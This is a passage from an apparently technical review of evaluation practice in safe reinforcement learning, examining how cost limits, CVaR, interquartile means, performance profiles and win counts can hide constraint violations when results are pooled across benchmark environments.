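In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) scale the cost limit with task difficulty, using 5 in three velocity tasks and 20, 35 and 40 in the Goal, Push and Button navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 9.0 in Button with the limit of 40, compared with 5.6 at a limit of 25 in Spoor and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the two implementations differ, but the looser limit seems to make it easier to distinguish between algorithms.

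The drawback of setting a different limit for each task is that "safe" means something different in each one. PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost of 38 in Button is within Li and colleagues' limit for that task, but it would be almost twice their limit for Goal. Looser limits where hazards are harder to avoid make sense for comparing algorithms, but they make less sense for deciding whether a robot is safe to use, because a collision that was hard to avoid does just as much harm.

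Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at two or three cost limits per task, including at least one where return changes steeply with cost and one where it changes little. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper. Even the stricter limit for PointButton1 is twice the usual limit of 25. These choices are based on PPO's curves, so they may suit other algorithms less well.

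The choice of cost limits also affects methods that accept a range of them. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses limits of up to 50 in its two robot navigation tasks but up to 15 in its velocity tasks. An average over the range would cover different limits in different environments.

### Sweeps over α

Researchers can vary α in training, where it changes what the algorithm learns, or in evaluation, where it changes only how they summarise the episodes. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains one algorithm at more than two values of α and reports the results for each.

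*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* comes closest to reporting results at several risk levels, as it compares two values of α. Its algorithm OQ-SAC, a variant of SAC, penalises the mean of the worst 25% of predicted costs (α = 25%). A second version penalises the mean of all predicted costs (α = 100%). In HalfCheetah and Hopper, with three runs each, both versions kept the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes within the limit of 25 in every run. In Hopper, the version with α = 100% also had the higher return.

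A cautious α was therefore unnecessary in these two tasks. Both versions used a large fixed penalty on cost, chosen separately for each task, and this penalty may have mattered more than α. In PointGoal1, however, four families of stricter constraints all failed, including two that used CVaR at 10%. As the penalties grew, return approached zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. Showing where, if anywhere, α makes a difference would require more runs at intermediate values.

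*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* describes a way to test many risk levels without training a separate policy for each one. The policy takes the risk level α as an input, so after one training run researchers can test it at as many values of α as they like, from cautious to risk-neutral.

A sweep over α in evaluation is cheaper still, because one list of episodic costs gives the CVaR at every α. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* provides two points on this curve for five algorithms in PointGoal1. Each algorithm had three runs, or four for PPO-Lagrangian, with 100 evaluation episodes per run and a limit of 25. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

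| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost (α = 100%) | CVaR at α = 10% | Share of total cost from the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |

CPO has the lowest mean cost and is the only algorithm within the limit, but three of the other four have a lower tail cost. Its curve must cross theirs somewhere between α = 100% and α = 10%. A designer would therefore rank CPO safest on average cost but not on the worst tenth of episodes. CPO also hardly performs the task.

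Tail results from different papers are comparable only if α, the cost limit and the episode length match. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports tail results at α = 10%, with a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps. It notes that *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports CVaR at α = 50% and 25%, with a cost limit of 10 and episodes of 400 steps, in modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1.

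### Tail measures on mixed environments

A CVaR computed over episodes pooled from several environments mostly reflects the environment with the highest costs. Suppose there are eight environments with 100 episodes each, and every episode in one of them costs more than any episode in the other seven. The worst 10% of the pooled episodes are then 80 episodes from the costly environment. The pooled CVaR at 10% equals that environment's own CVaR at 80%, which is close to its mean, so it measures neither the tail of that environment nor the costs in the other seven.

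More generally, with n environments of equal size, the pooled CVaR at α equals the costly environment's CVaR at nα, as long as nα is at most 100%. With 20 environments and α = 5%, the pooled CVaR is that environment's mean cost.

PPO-Lagrangian's results in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* come fairly close to this case. Its mean cost is 548 in HalfCheetah and between 4 and 143 in the other seven tasks. A CVaR at 10% pooled over all eight tasks would be at least 548, because HalfCheetah alone has enough episodes to fill the worst tenth. In Hopper, the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes is 18. If every Hopper episode had a cost of 100, four times the limit, the pooled CVaR would not change. Dividing costs by the limit would not help, since all eight tasks have a limit of 25.

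Mixing results from different limits causes a similar problem. If an algorithm uses most of its allowance at limits of 10, 20 and 40, its highest raw costs come from the loosest limit. If we divide each cost by its limit, the highest ratios tend to come from the strictest limit, where even a small overshoot is a large fraction of the limit.

### Curves for each environment

Plotting the results against the cost limit preserves information that these averages lose. Each environment gets its own panel, with the limit on the horizontal axis and two curves, one for return and one for mean cost. A diagonal line marks where the cost equals the limit. An algorithm that adapts well has a cost curve just below the diagonal. The policy with a cost of 17 has a flat cost curve that lies above the diagonal at a limit of 10 and below it at 20, which shows that the policy exceeds the lower limit and does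 not adapt to changes in the limit.

A similar panel can show CVaR against α at one fixed limit d. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the mean cost, and it rises as α falls. A horizontal line at d shows how far into the tail the policy stays within the limit. The curves for the policies behind CPO's results in PointGoal1 would start below the line on average and end far above it.

Such a plot can miss bends in the curve if it covers too few limits. For example, a straight line between results at 25 and 150 would miss the bend that Spoor and colleagues found near a cost of 20 in PointCircle1. Markers at the tested limits show readers which points were measured and which parts of the curve were only drawn in.

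Liu and colleagues have a reasonable case for averaging across cost limits instead. An algorithm that works at several limits is more useful than one that works at only one, and a single figure per task makes it practical to compare seven algorithms in 38 tasks. Averaging over three limits, with three runs at each, also reduces noise. They compare their approach to the area under a curve, a standard way to summarise a classifier's performance over all its decision thresholds.

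The average cost ratio, however, doesn't measure versatility. An algorithm that adapts almost perfectly, with costs of 9.9, 19.8 and 39.6 at limits of 10, 20 and 40, has an average ratio of 0.99, the same as the policy that ignores the limit and always has a cost of 17. The area under a curve makes sense when good results at one threshold can compensate for poor results at another. That may be acceptable for return, if nobody knows which limit a future user will need, but not for the constraint, because a user with a limit of 10 gains nothing from compliance at 40.

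Clipping each ratio at the limit before averaging would fix part of the problem. The adaptive algorithm would then have an average excess of 0, and the indifferent policy 0.23. Counting the limits met would also distinguish them, since the adaptive algorithm meets all three and the indifferent policy meets two. Either figure could be reported next to the average return while keeping the table short.

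Full curves take more computation when each limit requires new training. In Spoor and colleagues' study, a run took about 23 processor core-hours, so adding one limit for one algorithm would take about 1,840 core-hours across eight tasks with ten runs each. Models like CDT need much less extra computation because they can use the same trained policy at every limit. Liu and colleagues had already run every algorithm at all three limits, so reporting the results separately would only have required a longer table, with 1,596 numbers instead of 532.

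## Interquartile means and performance profiles

The best argument for combining environments is that a summary of all the runs together can be fairly precise, even when each environment has only a few runs and its own results are noisy. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) made this case in detail in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* and proposed statistical tools designed for scores where higher is better. Several safe reinforcement learning papers have since applied one of these tools, the interquartile mean, to cost, where it can hide the worst failures.

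### The Atari 100k study

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 video games. An algorithm gets 100,000 steps of training per game, which is two to three hours of play. Researchers rescale the scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then average the runs for each game and usually report the median of the 26 averages. Most papers used three or five runs per game.

Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. They repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100, treated each set as a separate experiment, and computed its median. The 18,200 training runs, which included some extra checks, took 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU computing.

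The medians varied so much that some published rankings could be due to chance. OTR ranks ahead of DER in the published figures, but the larger samples suggest that DER may be better. The median is also biased with few runs. SPR's expected median shifts by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 advantage over a version of DrQ.

SPR was compared with a copy of itself whose scores had been raised by a fixed percentage, to find out how many runs a fair comparison needs. Detecting a 25% improvement from medians took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with no improvement, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

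Agarwal and colleagues also object to the usual alternative, a table of mean scores for each game. They argue that such tables overwhelm readers when they cover more than a few games, and that authors often leave out the standard deviations. Even with standard deviations, a table gives an incomplete picture of results that have several peaks or a heavy tail. When they plotted DER's 100 runs for each game, most of the distributions were skewed, had heavy tails or had several peaks.

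For a single game, a 95% confidence interval needs at least 20 to 30 runs before it contains the true mean about 95% of the time, and for many games 30 runs are not enough. For a summary over all 26 games, 5 to 10 runs per game are enough. A researcher with five runs per environment can therefore draw fairly reliable conclusions about the benchmark as a whole, but much less reliable ones about any one environment.

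The objection to long tables is weaker in safe reinforcement learning, where benchmarks are often smaller. CRAX, for example, has eight environments at each level. Plotting every run would address the objection about odd-shaped distributions, but it would not solve the problem of having too few runs per environment.

### How the tools work

Suppose there are M environments with N runs each, and xₘₙ is the normalised score of run n in environment m. The stratified bootstrap estimates how much a summary would vary if the researchers repeated all the training:

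1. In each environment, draw N runs at random from the N available. The same run can come up more than once.
2. Combine the draws from all the environments and compute the summary.
3. Repeat these steps thousands of times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% interval.

"Stratified" means drawing runs separately for each environment, so every environment keeps its weight. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) has three runs for each of 56 Atari tasks, so each of its 50,000 repetitions draws 168 runs. Agarwal and colleagues warn that intervals based on three runs tend to be too narrow.

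The interquartile mean (IQM) is the mean of the middle half of the scores. Sort all MN scores from the lowest, x₍₁₎, to the highest, and drop a quarter at each end:

IQM = (2/MN) Σ x₍ₖ₎, for k from MN/4 + 1 to 3MN/4

One very large score can dominate the mean but not the interquartile mean (IQM). The IQM is also less noisy and less biased than the median. As the number of runs increases from 3 to 100, SPR's expected IQM changes by 0.006 and its expected median by 0.05.

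The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target score γ, usually 1:

gap = (1/MN) Σ max(0, γ − xₘₙ)

It gives no credit for exceeding the target.

The probability of improvement is the chance that algorithm X beats algorithm Y in a randomly chosen environment:

P(X > Y) = (1/M) Σ P(Xₘ > Yₘ)

The estimate of each term is the average score over all pairings of a run of X with a run of Y in that environment, where a win for X scores 1 and a tie scores ½.

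Finally, the performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each value τ:

F(τ) = (1/MN) Σ 1{xₘₙ > τ}

The bootstrap adds a confidence band around the curve. If scores can't be negative, the area under the curve is the mean, and twice the part of that area between the heights of 25% and 75% is the IQM.

### The tools applied to cost

Suppose a benchmark has eight environments with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. A patchy algorithm has a mean episodic cost of 10 in every run of six environments and 500 in every run of the other two. A uniform algorithm has a cost of 20 in all 40 runs.

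| Summary of cost | Patchy | Uniform | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQM | 10 | 20 | Patchy |
| Chance of having the lower cost | 75% | 25% | Patchy |
| Mean | 132.5 | 20 | Uniform |
| Average excess ÷ limit | 4.75 | 0 | Uniform |
| Mean of the highest quarter | 500 | 20 | Uniform |
| Runs over the limit | 25% | 0% | Uniform |

The IQM of 10 does not reflect the patchy algorithm's failures in two environments, because it excludes the ten highest of the 40 costs, which are all the runs from those environments. The IQM would still be 10 if each of those runs had a cost of 5,000. If a third environment failed in the same way, the IQM would rise to 132.5.

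The IQM can be below the cost limit even when most runs exceed the limit. With 40 runs, the IQM leaves out the ten lowest and ten highest costs and averages the other 20. If 19 of those 20 costs are 26 and the other is 0, the IQM is 24.7, although 29 of the 40 runs exceeded the limit of 25.

Dropping extremes makes more sense for reward than for cost. In a study of 55 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that two algorithms had normalised scores above 50 in the game James Bond, or more than 50 times the human level. Such scores inflate the average but are weak evidence of how an algorithm does on the other 54 games, so it is reasonable to leave them out when describing typical performance. High costs are harder to justify leaving out because they are the harm the constraint is meant to limit.

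Trimming can hide failures in reward too, because the IQM also drops the lowest quarter of scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest other summaries for poor results, including the optimality gap and the mean of the lowest 25% of runs. The equivalent for cost is the mean of the highest 25% of runs, which is 500 for the patchy algorithm. Like the pooled CVaR in the previous section, this mean may describe only the environments with the highest costs.

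The optimality gap must be reversed to measure cost. The original formula, applied to cost divided by the limit with a target of 1, measures unused allowance. A policy exactly at the limit and one at 20 times the limit would both score 0, the best possible result, while a policy with a cost of 10 would score 0.6. The reversed version is the clipped excess from the discussion of Safety Gym, in units of the limit. It is the most useful of the four numbers for checking a constraint. But it is less robust than the original, because the shortfall of a non-negative score can't exceed γ, while the excess of a cost has no such ceiling.

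The probability of improvement does not account for the size of a difference. The patchy algorithm has the lower cost in six of the eight environments, so its probability of improvement is 75%. But its cost is 10 units lower in each of those six environments and 480 units higher in each of the other two.

### A performance profile of cost

The performance profile works much better for costs. With every cost divided by its limit, the profile plots the share of runs above each multiple of the limit. A lower curve is now better, and its height at 1 is the share of runs that exceed the limit.

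For the patchy algorithm, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 25% at a value of 0.4, stays there until 20, and then drops to zero. This shows that a quarter of the runs exceed the limit by a factor of 20. The IQM leaves out these runs because it uses only the area between the heights of 25% and 75%.

However, like any pooled chart, the curve doesn't show where the violations occur.

The confidence band gives a clue, because the bootstrap uses the environment labels. By a formula in Agarwal and colleagues' paper, the variance of the curve's height at τ is:

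(1/M²N) Σ Fₘ(τ)(1 − Fₘ(τ))

Here Fₘ(τ) is the share of runs above τ in environment m. If two environments always fail and six never do, every term is zero and the band has no width. If one run fails in each of six environments and two fail in each of the other two, the standard deviation is about 6.7 percentage points, so the band extends about 13 points either side of 25%. An unusually narrow band therefore suggests that the failures are concentrated in particular environments, but it doesn't identify them. Readers who don't know this could easily find a narrow band reassuring.

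Agarwal and colleagues also discuss an older kind of profile, which averages the runs in each environment first and then plots the share of environments above each value. Its height at 1 is the share of environments whose average cost exceeds the limit, or 100% minus the safety percentage in CRAX. They prefer the profile of individual runs because it is unbiased and usually less noisy. For cost, the profile of individual runs also shows when one run in ten exceeds the limit, even if the other nine bring the average below it.

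### New runs and new environments

The stratified bootstrap resamples runs but not environments, so its interval estimates how results would vary if the researchers trained again in the same environments. It doesn't estimate performance in a new environment. In the example, the patchy algorithm's five runs in each environment are identical, so every resample gives the same IQM. The paper would report an IQM of 10 with a 95% interval from 10 to 10, which would make the algorithm look certain to be safe.

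For studies with only one or two runs per task, Agarwal and colleagues describe a version that redraws the tasks as well as the runs. It gave much wider intervals on the 55 Atari games. If we redraw the eight environments in the example, the 95% interval for the patchy algorithm's mean cost is 10 to about 316, and the IQM exceeds the limit in about a third of the redraws. Even this version treats the environments as a random sample, which they are not.

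The bootstrap also can't produce a failure that didn't occur in the original runs. If one training run in ten produces an unsafe policy, all five runs in an experiment will be safe about 59% of the time, and in those cases every bootstrap resample will be safe too.

### Use in safe reinforcement learning

*Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) has the same design as the example, with eight tasks and five runs each. It introduces C-TRPO, a relative of CPO that builds the cost limit into the region where each update can move the policy. Its main chart shows the IQM of final cost, with bootstrap intervals, for ten algorithms. The paper labels an algorithm "probably safe" if the IQM is below the limit and "probably unsafe" otherwise. The IQM leaves out the ten highest costs, so an algorithm could exceed the limit in every run of two tasks and still be labeled "probably safe". The chart can't show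 whether that happened, but an appendix has learning curves for each environment.

Milosevic and colleagues also combine eight environments with five runs each, and they judge from the IQMs of reward and cost that VT-MPO, one of the two versions of their survival-based method, has the best overall trade-off. They also publish results for each environment, so we can estimate what the IQM leaves out. The estimates below treat the five runs in an environment as equal, so the true IQMs will be somewhat different:

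| Algorithm | IQM of cost | Mean cost | Environments over the limit of 25 | Highest cost in any environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-MPO | 5.9 | 48.3 | 2 of 8 | 303 |
| CPO | 19.7 | 22.2 | 2 of 8 | 41 |
| AS-SAC | 21.0 | 59.5 | 3 of 8 | 311 |
| C-TRPO | 22.5 | 20.7 | 3 of 8 | 32 |

VT-MPO has by far the lowest IQM cost, but its mean cost is almost twice the limit. The difference comes from CarButton and PointGoal, where its costs are 303 and 59.6. Those ten runs are almost certainly the ten that the IQM drops. C-TRPO has the highest IQM of the four but the lowest mean, and its violations are mild. Milosevic and colleagues state that neither version of their method met the limit in CarButton or PointGoal, so only a reader who relied on the summary chart would miss these failures.

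The IQM can also hide failures within a single environment. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* uses it to combine ten runs because it is robust to outliers. In its three-room maze, with a cost limit of 5, CPO has an IQM of 1.3 and a mean of 21.4. The two highest costs, which the IQM leaves out, must have averaged about 100. SafeDSR, the paper's own method, has an IQM of 5.8, only slightly over the limit, but a mean of 26.0. The main charts show the IQMs, and an appendix lists the means, standard deviations and quartiles.

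Other papers report the excluded results more openly. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses IQMs for both reward and the total number of falls. It also reports the number of falls before a robot reaches a target performance. That average can include only the runs that reached the target, but the paper labels each result with the number of runs that did and marks the ones that never did. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) prints the worst violation next to the IQM.

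Some papers follow the advice on uncertainty but do not use the IQM for cost. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals for each environment by resampling individual evaluation episodes. These intervals capture chance variation between episodes but not between the three or five training runs, so they are probably too narrow to indicate what retraining would produce. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports how often cost exceeds the limit and how often it exceeds four times the limit. These frequencies are the values of a cost profile at one and four times the limit, although none of these papers appears to plot the whole curve.

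### What Agarwal and colleagues recommended

Agarwal and colleagues don't deserve blame for these problems, because they developed their tools on game scores and robot-control rewards, and their examples contain no safety constraints. They also wrote that no single summary is enough to judge progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that presents their tools, advises readers to add worst-case and tail measures such as CVaR for safety-critical tasks.

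They also urged researchers to publish the results of every run, and released their own. Publishing every run would solve most of the problems described here, whichever summary a paper put in its main chart. Anyone with the patchy algorithm's 40 costs and their environment labels could immediately find the two environments where it fails.

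## When algorithms rank differently in different environments

Tomilin and colleagues tested eight algorithms in 24 environments, and each of the eight came first in at least one, including unconstrained PPO. Coming first here means having the highest mean reward among the algorithms with a mean cost below the limit of 25. Their full table of results gives these winners:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
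|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | P3O |
| Point Push | FOCOPS | FOCOPS | FOCOPS |
| Point Circle | CRPO | CRPO | FOCOPS |
| Reacher Reach | PPOSauté | CRPO | FOCOPS |
| Humanoid Velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | PPOPID |
| Humanoid Height | PPO | P3O | P3O |
| Spider Lift | P3O | P3O | P3O |
| Walker Pathway | P3O | PPO | PPOCost |

No method dominates, but the winner tends to depend on the type of task. In the nine navigation environments (the three Point tasks), FOCOPS wins five and P3O wins one. In the 12 environments where a robot has to move forward (the last four tasks), P3O wins seven and FOCOPS wins none.

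Some gaps are very large. In Point Push at Level 3, FOCOPS has a reward of 40.8, and the next-best safe algorithm has 5.9. In Walker Pathway at Level 1, FOCOPS earns 877 and P3O earns 9,137. Other gaps are too small to rank the algorithms reliably. PPOSauté comes closest to P3O in Walker Pathway, with 9,095, but the confidence intervals from ten runs extend about 30% either side of the mean, so another ten runs could easily put a different algorithm first.

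### Win counts and safe percentages

Tomilin and colleagues summarise these results by counting each algorithm's wins and the environments in which it was safe. The last column below is calculated from their full table and shows how many environments would count as safe if the test allowed a mean cost of up to 27:

| Algorithm | Wins | Safe environments (of 24) | Safe if the test allowed 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
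| P3O | 8 | 17 | 21 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 23 |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 21 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 24 |
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 6 | 6 |

A different algorithm comes first on each measure. P3O has the most wins but is safe in only 71% of the environments, while PPO-Lagrangian is safe in 96% but wins in only two.

Both counts have advantages over averages. A win count follows Safety Gym's rule that meeting the limit comes before reward. It also needs no normalisation, so a task with rewards in the thousands counts the same as one with rewards below 20. With a safe percentage, a low cost in one environment can't offset an excess in another.

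Neither shows how large the differences are. At Level 1, PPOCost and PPO-Lagrangian are each safe in seven of the eight environments. PPO-Lagrangian fails only in Point Circle, with a cost of 25.3, while PPOCost fails only in Point Push, with a cost of 150.8, six times the limit.

P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO, PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID exceed the cost limit 27 times between them, but by 2 or less in 20 of those cases. This is why their safe counts rise so much in the last column, while those of PPO, PPOCost and PPOSauté don't change. A small excess can also decide which algorithm wins. In Point Goal at Level 1, FOCOPS has the highest reward of all eight algorithms, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 is over the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian wins with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

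Neither count shows whether the winning algorithm does the task. P3O wins Spider Lift at Level 3 with a reward of 0.1. Five of the algorithms earn 0.1 or less there and count as safe, apparently because the robot hardly walks. The other three earn more than 15, but their costs are above 100. It would be fairer to say no algorithm solved this environment. FOCOPS has a similar problem more often. Twelve of its 20 safe results come from the forward-movement tasks, and in ten of those 12 it earns less than a fifth of the best safe reward.

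A win count also depends on which algorithms are compared. PPO-Lagrangian's two wins are both over PPOPID, which works in nearly the same way, and both are by about 1%. If Tomilin and colleagues had left PPO-Lagrangian out, PPOPID would have three wins instead of one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) treats tasks as voters and compares voting rules for combining their preferences. In these terms, a win count is plurality voting, which uses only each voter's first choice, so similar candidates can split the vote. Plurality does satisfy population consistency, which means that an algorithm that wins in each of two separate groups of environments also wins in the two groups combined.

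The counts cover only the trained policies. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the algorithms exceeded the limit during training at Level 1. P3O, the algorithm with the most wins, had the largest total excess in every task except Point Circle.

### Limits that do not bind

A cost limit is non-binding if the best policy would meet it even without a constraint. Unconstrained PPO gives a rough test of this. Its cost stays under 25 in Walker Pathway at Levels 1 and 2 and in Humanoid Height at Level 1, and it wins two of these three environments. A safe percentage of 25 at Level 1 is therefore no evidence that an algorithm responds to cost.

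These environments are still useful for measuring how much reward an algorithm gives up when there is nothing to constrain. In Walker Pathway at Level 2, the best of the other seven algorithms earns 28% less than PPO. In Humanoid Height at Level 1, CRPO earns 65% less. This may be because CRAX's adjustable penalties respond to the cost per step, not per episode. If a robot falls early, its short episode can have a high cost per step and raise the penalty, even though the total cost is well under the limit.

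PPO is only a rough test of whether a cost limit binds, because it may not find the best policy. Tomilin and colleagues also trained SAC without a constraint in Humanoid Height at Level 1, and it exceeded the limit that PPO had met, so the limit may bind for a stronger learner.

The share of non-binding limits also differs between benchmarks. In *OmniSafe*, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report results for 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the same limit of 25. Unconstrained PPO exceeds that limit in all of them. An algorithm that ignores cost would be safe in 0% of those tasks but 25% of CRAX's Level 1, so safe percentages from the two benchmarks are not comparable. If a paper reports PPO's cost for each environment, readers can see which limits had any effect.

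### Undominated algorithms in SafeOR-Gym

There are ways to compare algorithms within an environment without reducing the comparison to a single winner. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, built nine environments from industrial planning problems, such as running a power grid, restocking a supply chain and scheduling maintenance. They argue that merging reward and violation into one number can obscure the trade-off between them. They therefore compare eight algorithms in three steps, separately for each environment:

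1. Keep only the undominated (Pareto-efficient) algorithms, which no other algorithm beats on both reward and violation.
2. Rescale reward and violation to run from 0 to 1 within the environment, then score each remaining algorithm as w × reward − (1 − w) × violation, for 101 weights w between 0 and 1.
3. Name as best the algorithm that has the highest score over the largest share of the weights.

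The first step is hard to object to, because it doesn't require deciding how much reward a given amount of safety is worth. Wagner and colleagues apply the same idea in their results table, but they print dominated results in grey instead of removing them. However, an undominated algorithm can still be unsafe, because the algorithm with the highest reward is always undominated, whatever its cost.

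The later steps can then choose an algorithm that is extremely unsafe. This happens in the environment for scheduling the maintenance of compressors, where the limit is again 25. The last column is calculated from the published rewards and costs, with both rescaled over all eight algorithms:

| Undominated algorithm | Reward | Cost | Weights w at which it scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,273 | 20 | 0 to 0.36 |
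| FOCOPS | −1,143 | 616 | 0.36 to 0.60 |
| SAC-Lagrangian and SACPID (tied) | −274 | 11,461 | 0.60 to 1 |

SAC-Lagrangian and SACPID (a version of SAC that adjusts its penalty with a PID controller) have the widest range, so Ramanujam and colleagues name them as best. But both have a cost of about 458 times the limit, while TRPO-Lagrangian meets the limit.

The rescaling causes this. The highest cost in the environment is 11,676, so after rescaling, costs of 20 and 616 differ by only 0.05. The formula doesn't include the cost limit. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that normalisation can shrink large differences in violation and so favour high-reward methods over a wider range of weights. In four of the eight environments in their main comparison, the algorithm they name as best exceeds the cost limit of 25. No algorithm met the limit in three of those four. If they had first removed the algorithms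 over the limit wherever at least one met it, only the maintenance result would have changed.

Unlike most benchmarks, SafeOR-Gym also allows an optimisation solver to find the best possible reward for most of its problems, because they are deterministic. In the supply-chain environment, CRPO is the only undominated learning algorithm, with a reward of 7,599 and no cost. The optimum is 11,266, and a simple rule that reorders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low earns 10,949. CRPO is therefore a poor choice there, but neither a win count nor a list of undominated algorithms would show this.

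### The argument for separate reports

The case for reporting each environment separately rests on four claims:

1. A constraint has to hold in each environment, not on average across them.
2. How algorithms compare depends on the environment.
3. A ranking over several environments therefore depends on which ones the researchers chose.
4. Readers can compute a summary from separate results, but they can't recover separate results from a summary.

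If these premises are true, a paper that gives only a summary across environments can hide constraint violations, and its ranking of algorithms may not apply to the reader's own task. Papers can still include a summary, but it can't replace the results for each environment.

The constraint E[C] ≤ d is defined for one policy in one environment, so it has to hold in each environment. In benchmarks like CRAX, the algorithm also trains a new policy for each environment. An average over 24 environments therefore combines the costs of at least 24 policies, which no one would run as a mixture.

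The exception, as with averages of normalised cost, is when costs share a unit and only total harm matters. Suppose a company's robots make 900 deliveries and 100 lifts a day, and cost is the damage in dollars. Algorithm A causes an average of $10 of damage per delivery and $60 per lift, while B causes an average of $20 for both. A's damage totals $15,000 a day and B's totals $20,000, so the company should prefer A, even if A exceeds a nominal limit of $25 per lift.

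But the company would still get the wrong answer from the usual benchmark average, which weights environments equally and gives a mean cost of $35 for A and $20 for B. The company needs the cost in each environment to calculate the correct total. The exception doesn't apply to CRAX because its costs have no common unit.

Some of the apparent dependence of rankings on the environment comes from other sources. CRAX's default settings come from software tuned for unconstrained locomotion, which may have put the PPO-based methods at a disadvantage in navigation. Tomilin and colleagues tested this in Point Push at Level 1 by narrowing PPO's clipping range for the probability ratio from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and P3O rose from 25–34 to 81–82, with costs within 1 of the limit. FOCOPS, which doesn't use this setting, earned about 50. With the narrower range, all three methods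 also slightly overtook FOCOPS in Point Goal. FOCOPS's strength in navigation may therefore result as much from the default settings as from the algorithm.

FOCOPS's weakness in forward movement may not be general either. FOCOPS earns a reward of 228 in CRAX's Humanoid Velocity task at Level 1, less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's. In the OmniSafe results for the Safety-Gymnasium version of the task, it earns a reward of 6,489 at a cost of 13.9, or 98% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. The two versions differ in both simulator and training, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap.

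The best evidence that rankings depend on the environment even after careful tuning comes from outside safe reinforcement learning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compares ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, with about 200 combinations of settings for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. ACT ranked first overall in continuous control, but BCQ ranked first in one set of mazes and DT in a set of tasks with a robotic hand. The experiments measured only reward, so they don't show how much safety rankings would change.

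If different algorithms lead on different tasks, the overall ranking should depend on the mix of tasks, as it does in CRAX. P3O leads FOCOPS by eight wins to six, partly because the benchmark has 12 forward-movement environments and nine navigation environments. Without Spider Lift, one of the eight tasks, FOCOPS would lead by six to five.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, describe the same problem across machine learning, where a different choice of tasks can substantially change how methods compare. Omi and colleagues measured how often it changes the winner. They drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets and checked whether ACT still came first:

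| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

A different winner here means one that beat ACT on both summary measures. With 25 datasets, the rate fell to about 10%, so a larger benchmark helps but doesn't remove the problem. The choice of tasks can also change a ranking only so far. If one algorithm were best in every environment, it would come first whichever environments were chosen. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann et al. (2026) found that most anomaly detection algorithms came first under some benchmark settings, but that consistently weak ones could not easily be made to win.

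Readers can't recover per-environment results from a pooled summary, because swapping the environment labels leaves the summary unchanged. They can compute a summary from per-environment results only if those results are detailed enough. CRAX's table of means is enough to reproduce its win counts and safe percentages and to test what a cost of 27 would change. Calculating an interquartile mean over runs, or the share of runs that exceed the limit, requires the result of every run, which the table doesn't give.

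### Benchmarks as samples

A defender of aggregation could reply that Spider Lift and the other environments matter only as a sample of tasks, used to estimate how well an algorithm does on tasks in general. On this view, the average is that estimate, and the individual results are mostly noise around it.

Results from a sample of tasks would be convincing if researchers could say which tasks the sample represents. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested whether results carry over between two popular simulations of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. If benchmarks represent tasks in general, an algorithm that succeeds in one version should succeed in the other. They ran each algorithm with 30 seeds. SAC did well in the OpenAI Gym version but struggled in the DeepMind version. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, did at least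 as well as SAC in the Gym version but earned no reward in the DeepMind version.

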